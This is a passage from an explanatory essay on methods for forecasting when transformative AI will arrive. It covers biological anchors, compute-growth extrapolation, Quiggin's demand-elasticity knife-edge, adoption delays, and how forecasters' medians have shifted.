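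The two sides also disagreed about testing the method on the past. In another invented exchange, which *Bio Anchors* reproduces, Open Philanthropy's side replies that the same method would have given a date of about 2050 in earlier years too. The date would then have stayed the same as time passed, which would answer the old joke that forecasters always put AI 30 years away. But a method can give the same wrong date every year, so a better test is whether its inputs predict the next few years. Cotra's growth rate for effective compute had failed that test by 2025.

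Karnofsky, who commissioned much of this work at Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of it in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful, because bounding a timeline requires weaker assumptions than predicting a date. If even pessimistic assumptions make training affordable within the century, a shortage of computing is a poor reason to expect AI much later. Cotra's conservative version gives a 60% chance by 2100.

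The method is less reliable for setting the earliest date transformative AI could arrive. Even when the estimate of required compute is high, the estimator may have missed a route that needs less. Anyone who used the 2020 report to dismiss transformative AI before 2036 relied on the part of it that has held up least well.

### Extending today's growth for ten years

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, skip the brain and start from recent growth rates. Computing per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year, investment in computing hardware grows 2.5 times, and the efficiency of methods improves threefold:

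1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to ten times a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply effective compute by 10¹⁰, so developers could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy running today.

The result depends heavily on how fast methods improve, which is disputed. If they improved by 1.9 times a year, as Patel and Han found in small experiments, the total after ten years would be about a hundred times lower. If they improved sixfold a year, the highest figure that Genewein and colleagues cite for training, it would be a thousand times higher, so the two totals differ by a factor of about 100,000.

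Investment is the weakest part of the extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips at the end of 2025. If that spending grew 2.5-fold each year, it would exceed the world's current annual output in less than seven years and reach about twenty times that output in ten. The trend can hold for a few years, but it could last a decade only if the economy had already been transformed.

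Genewein and colleagues argue that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and methods would cut the cost of a given AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Anyone could then afford what only the richest companies can do now, even if the best systems never improved. This forecast of lower costs is more solid than a forecast of new abilities, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the most useful work may keep shifting to larger and more expensive models.

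They also acknowledge that the link from compute to ability is uncertain. New abilities might grow in proportion to effective compute or only with its logarithm, and the current approach might reach its limits by the end of the decade. They write that uncertainty compounds so fast that the median forecast may not be much use for decisions.

Slower growth in compute would delay the predicted date, and the length of the delay depends on whether better methods come from more compute. The model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumes that they do. In that model, if growth in training compute fell from fivefold a year to two and a half, METR's time horizon would double about every six months instead of every three and a half. A thousandfold increase in the horizon would then take about five years instead of three. If methods kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute, the same slowdown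 would increase the time from three years to only about four.

Some recent evidence favors the weaker dependence on compute. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a study of Anthropic in which METR confidently concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The study relies on private data and Anthropic's internal measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check it.

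Cotra built a slowdown into her 2022 forecast. She gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so the probability rises by nearly four percentage points a year in the late 2030s and by one a year in the 2040s. She reasoned that budgets can rise quickly while they are small, but a spending boom that hasn't produced transformative AI will eventually run out of money. If growth is fast now and must slow later, the coming years have an unusually large share of the probability.

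### When cheaper computing changes the economy

Quiggin's 2005 essay deals with the step from capable machines to a transformed economy. If computing gets a thousand times cheaper, computers may still do mostly what they do now. Computing then becomes almost free, while the rest of the economy grows at its old pace. Alternatively, computers may take over more and more of what people produce, and each activity they take over starts to improve as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990.

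Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is ε, the quantity of computing people buy is proportional to price^(−ε), and their spending on it is proportional to price^(1−ε). The table shows the effect of a hundredfold fall in price.

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Spending on computing |
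|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 times as much | 0.4 times as much |
| 1 | 100 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 250 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times |

If the elasticity is below 1, computing shrinks as a share of the economy even as people use far more of it. If it is above 1, the share grows, and the growth rate of the whole economy moves toward that of computing. The share stays roughly constant only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which is why Quiggin called this a knife-edge. He thought the elasticity had so far been slightly above 1. It might stay there because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing.

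Quiggin writes in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (November 29, 2026) that AI is getting much cheaper to use and demand for it is growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to earn back what companies are spending on data centers. If superintelligent agents arrive, he writes, AI will take over the economy. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work unchanged, investors will lose most of their money and data center construction will stop abruptly. He currently finds the second outcome slightly more plausible.

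Chip sales, by contrast, seem to imply an elasticity of about 2.3, since computing per dollar has been rising 49% a year and the quantity sold has grown 2.5-fold a year. But buyers also want more chips because AI models have improved, and many are betting on revenue that has not arrived, so this estimate doesn't isolate the response to lower prices.

The price elasticity of demand for computing can also change. The past figure describes demand for machines that could do a limited range of jobs. If AI learns to do a new kind of work, demand for computing can jump with no change in price. Quiggin's argument is therefore best used as a test. If AI is on its way to transforming the economy, users' total spending on it should keep rising as its price falls.

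### How long adoption takes

People may take years to let an AI system do a job it can already do. Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly its effects are felt. Kapoor and Narayanan had developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

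Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery took four years and trials eight, instant discovery would shorten the process by only a third. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the length of trials as fixed, and they want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently.

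They also question the common practice of forecasting explosive progress by extending a trend in easily checked tasks to all research. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use such tasks. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones, so a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that the gap will close.

The opposing view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, is that superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. That is more plausible for software, which a company can change on its own, than for drugs, power lines or courts. Cheap AI would also make delay more expensive, which would add to the pressure for reform. How quickly institutions would respond is a separate empirical question that curves of computing or capability cannot settle.

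### The spread of current forecasts

People who know the same evidence still disagree by decades. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

Kokotajlo later led the *AI 2027* scenario. The group behind it now forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" level, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this requires. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again.

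The group's dates have moved in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows three of the scenario's authors moving to later dates during 2025, and two of them returning to earlier dates in early 2026. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* explains why one forecaster's median for human-level AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Corrections to the group's model contributed to the July change, and early results from a new model prompted the November one. Since his forecast moved four years in seven months, largely because the group revised its equations, its error range is at least four years.
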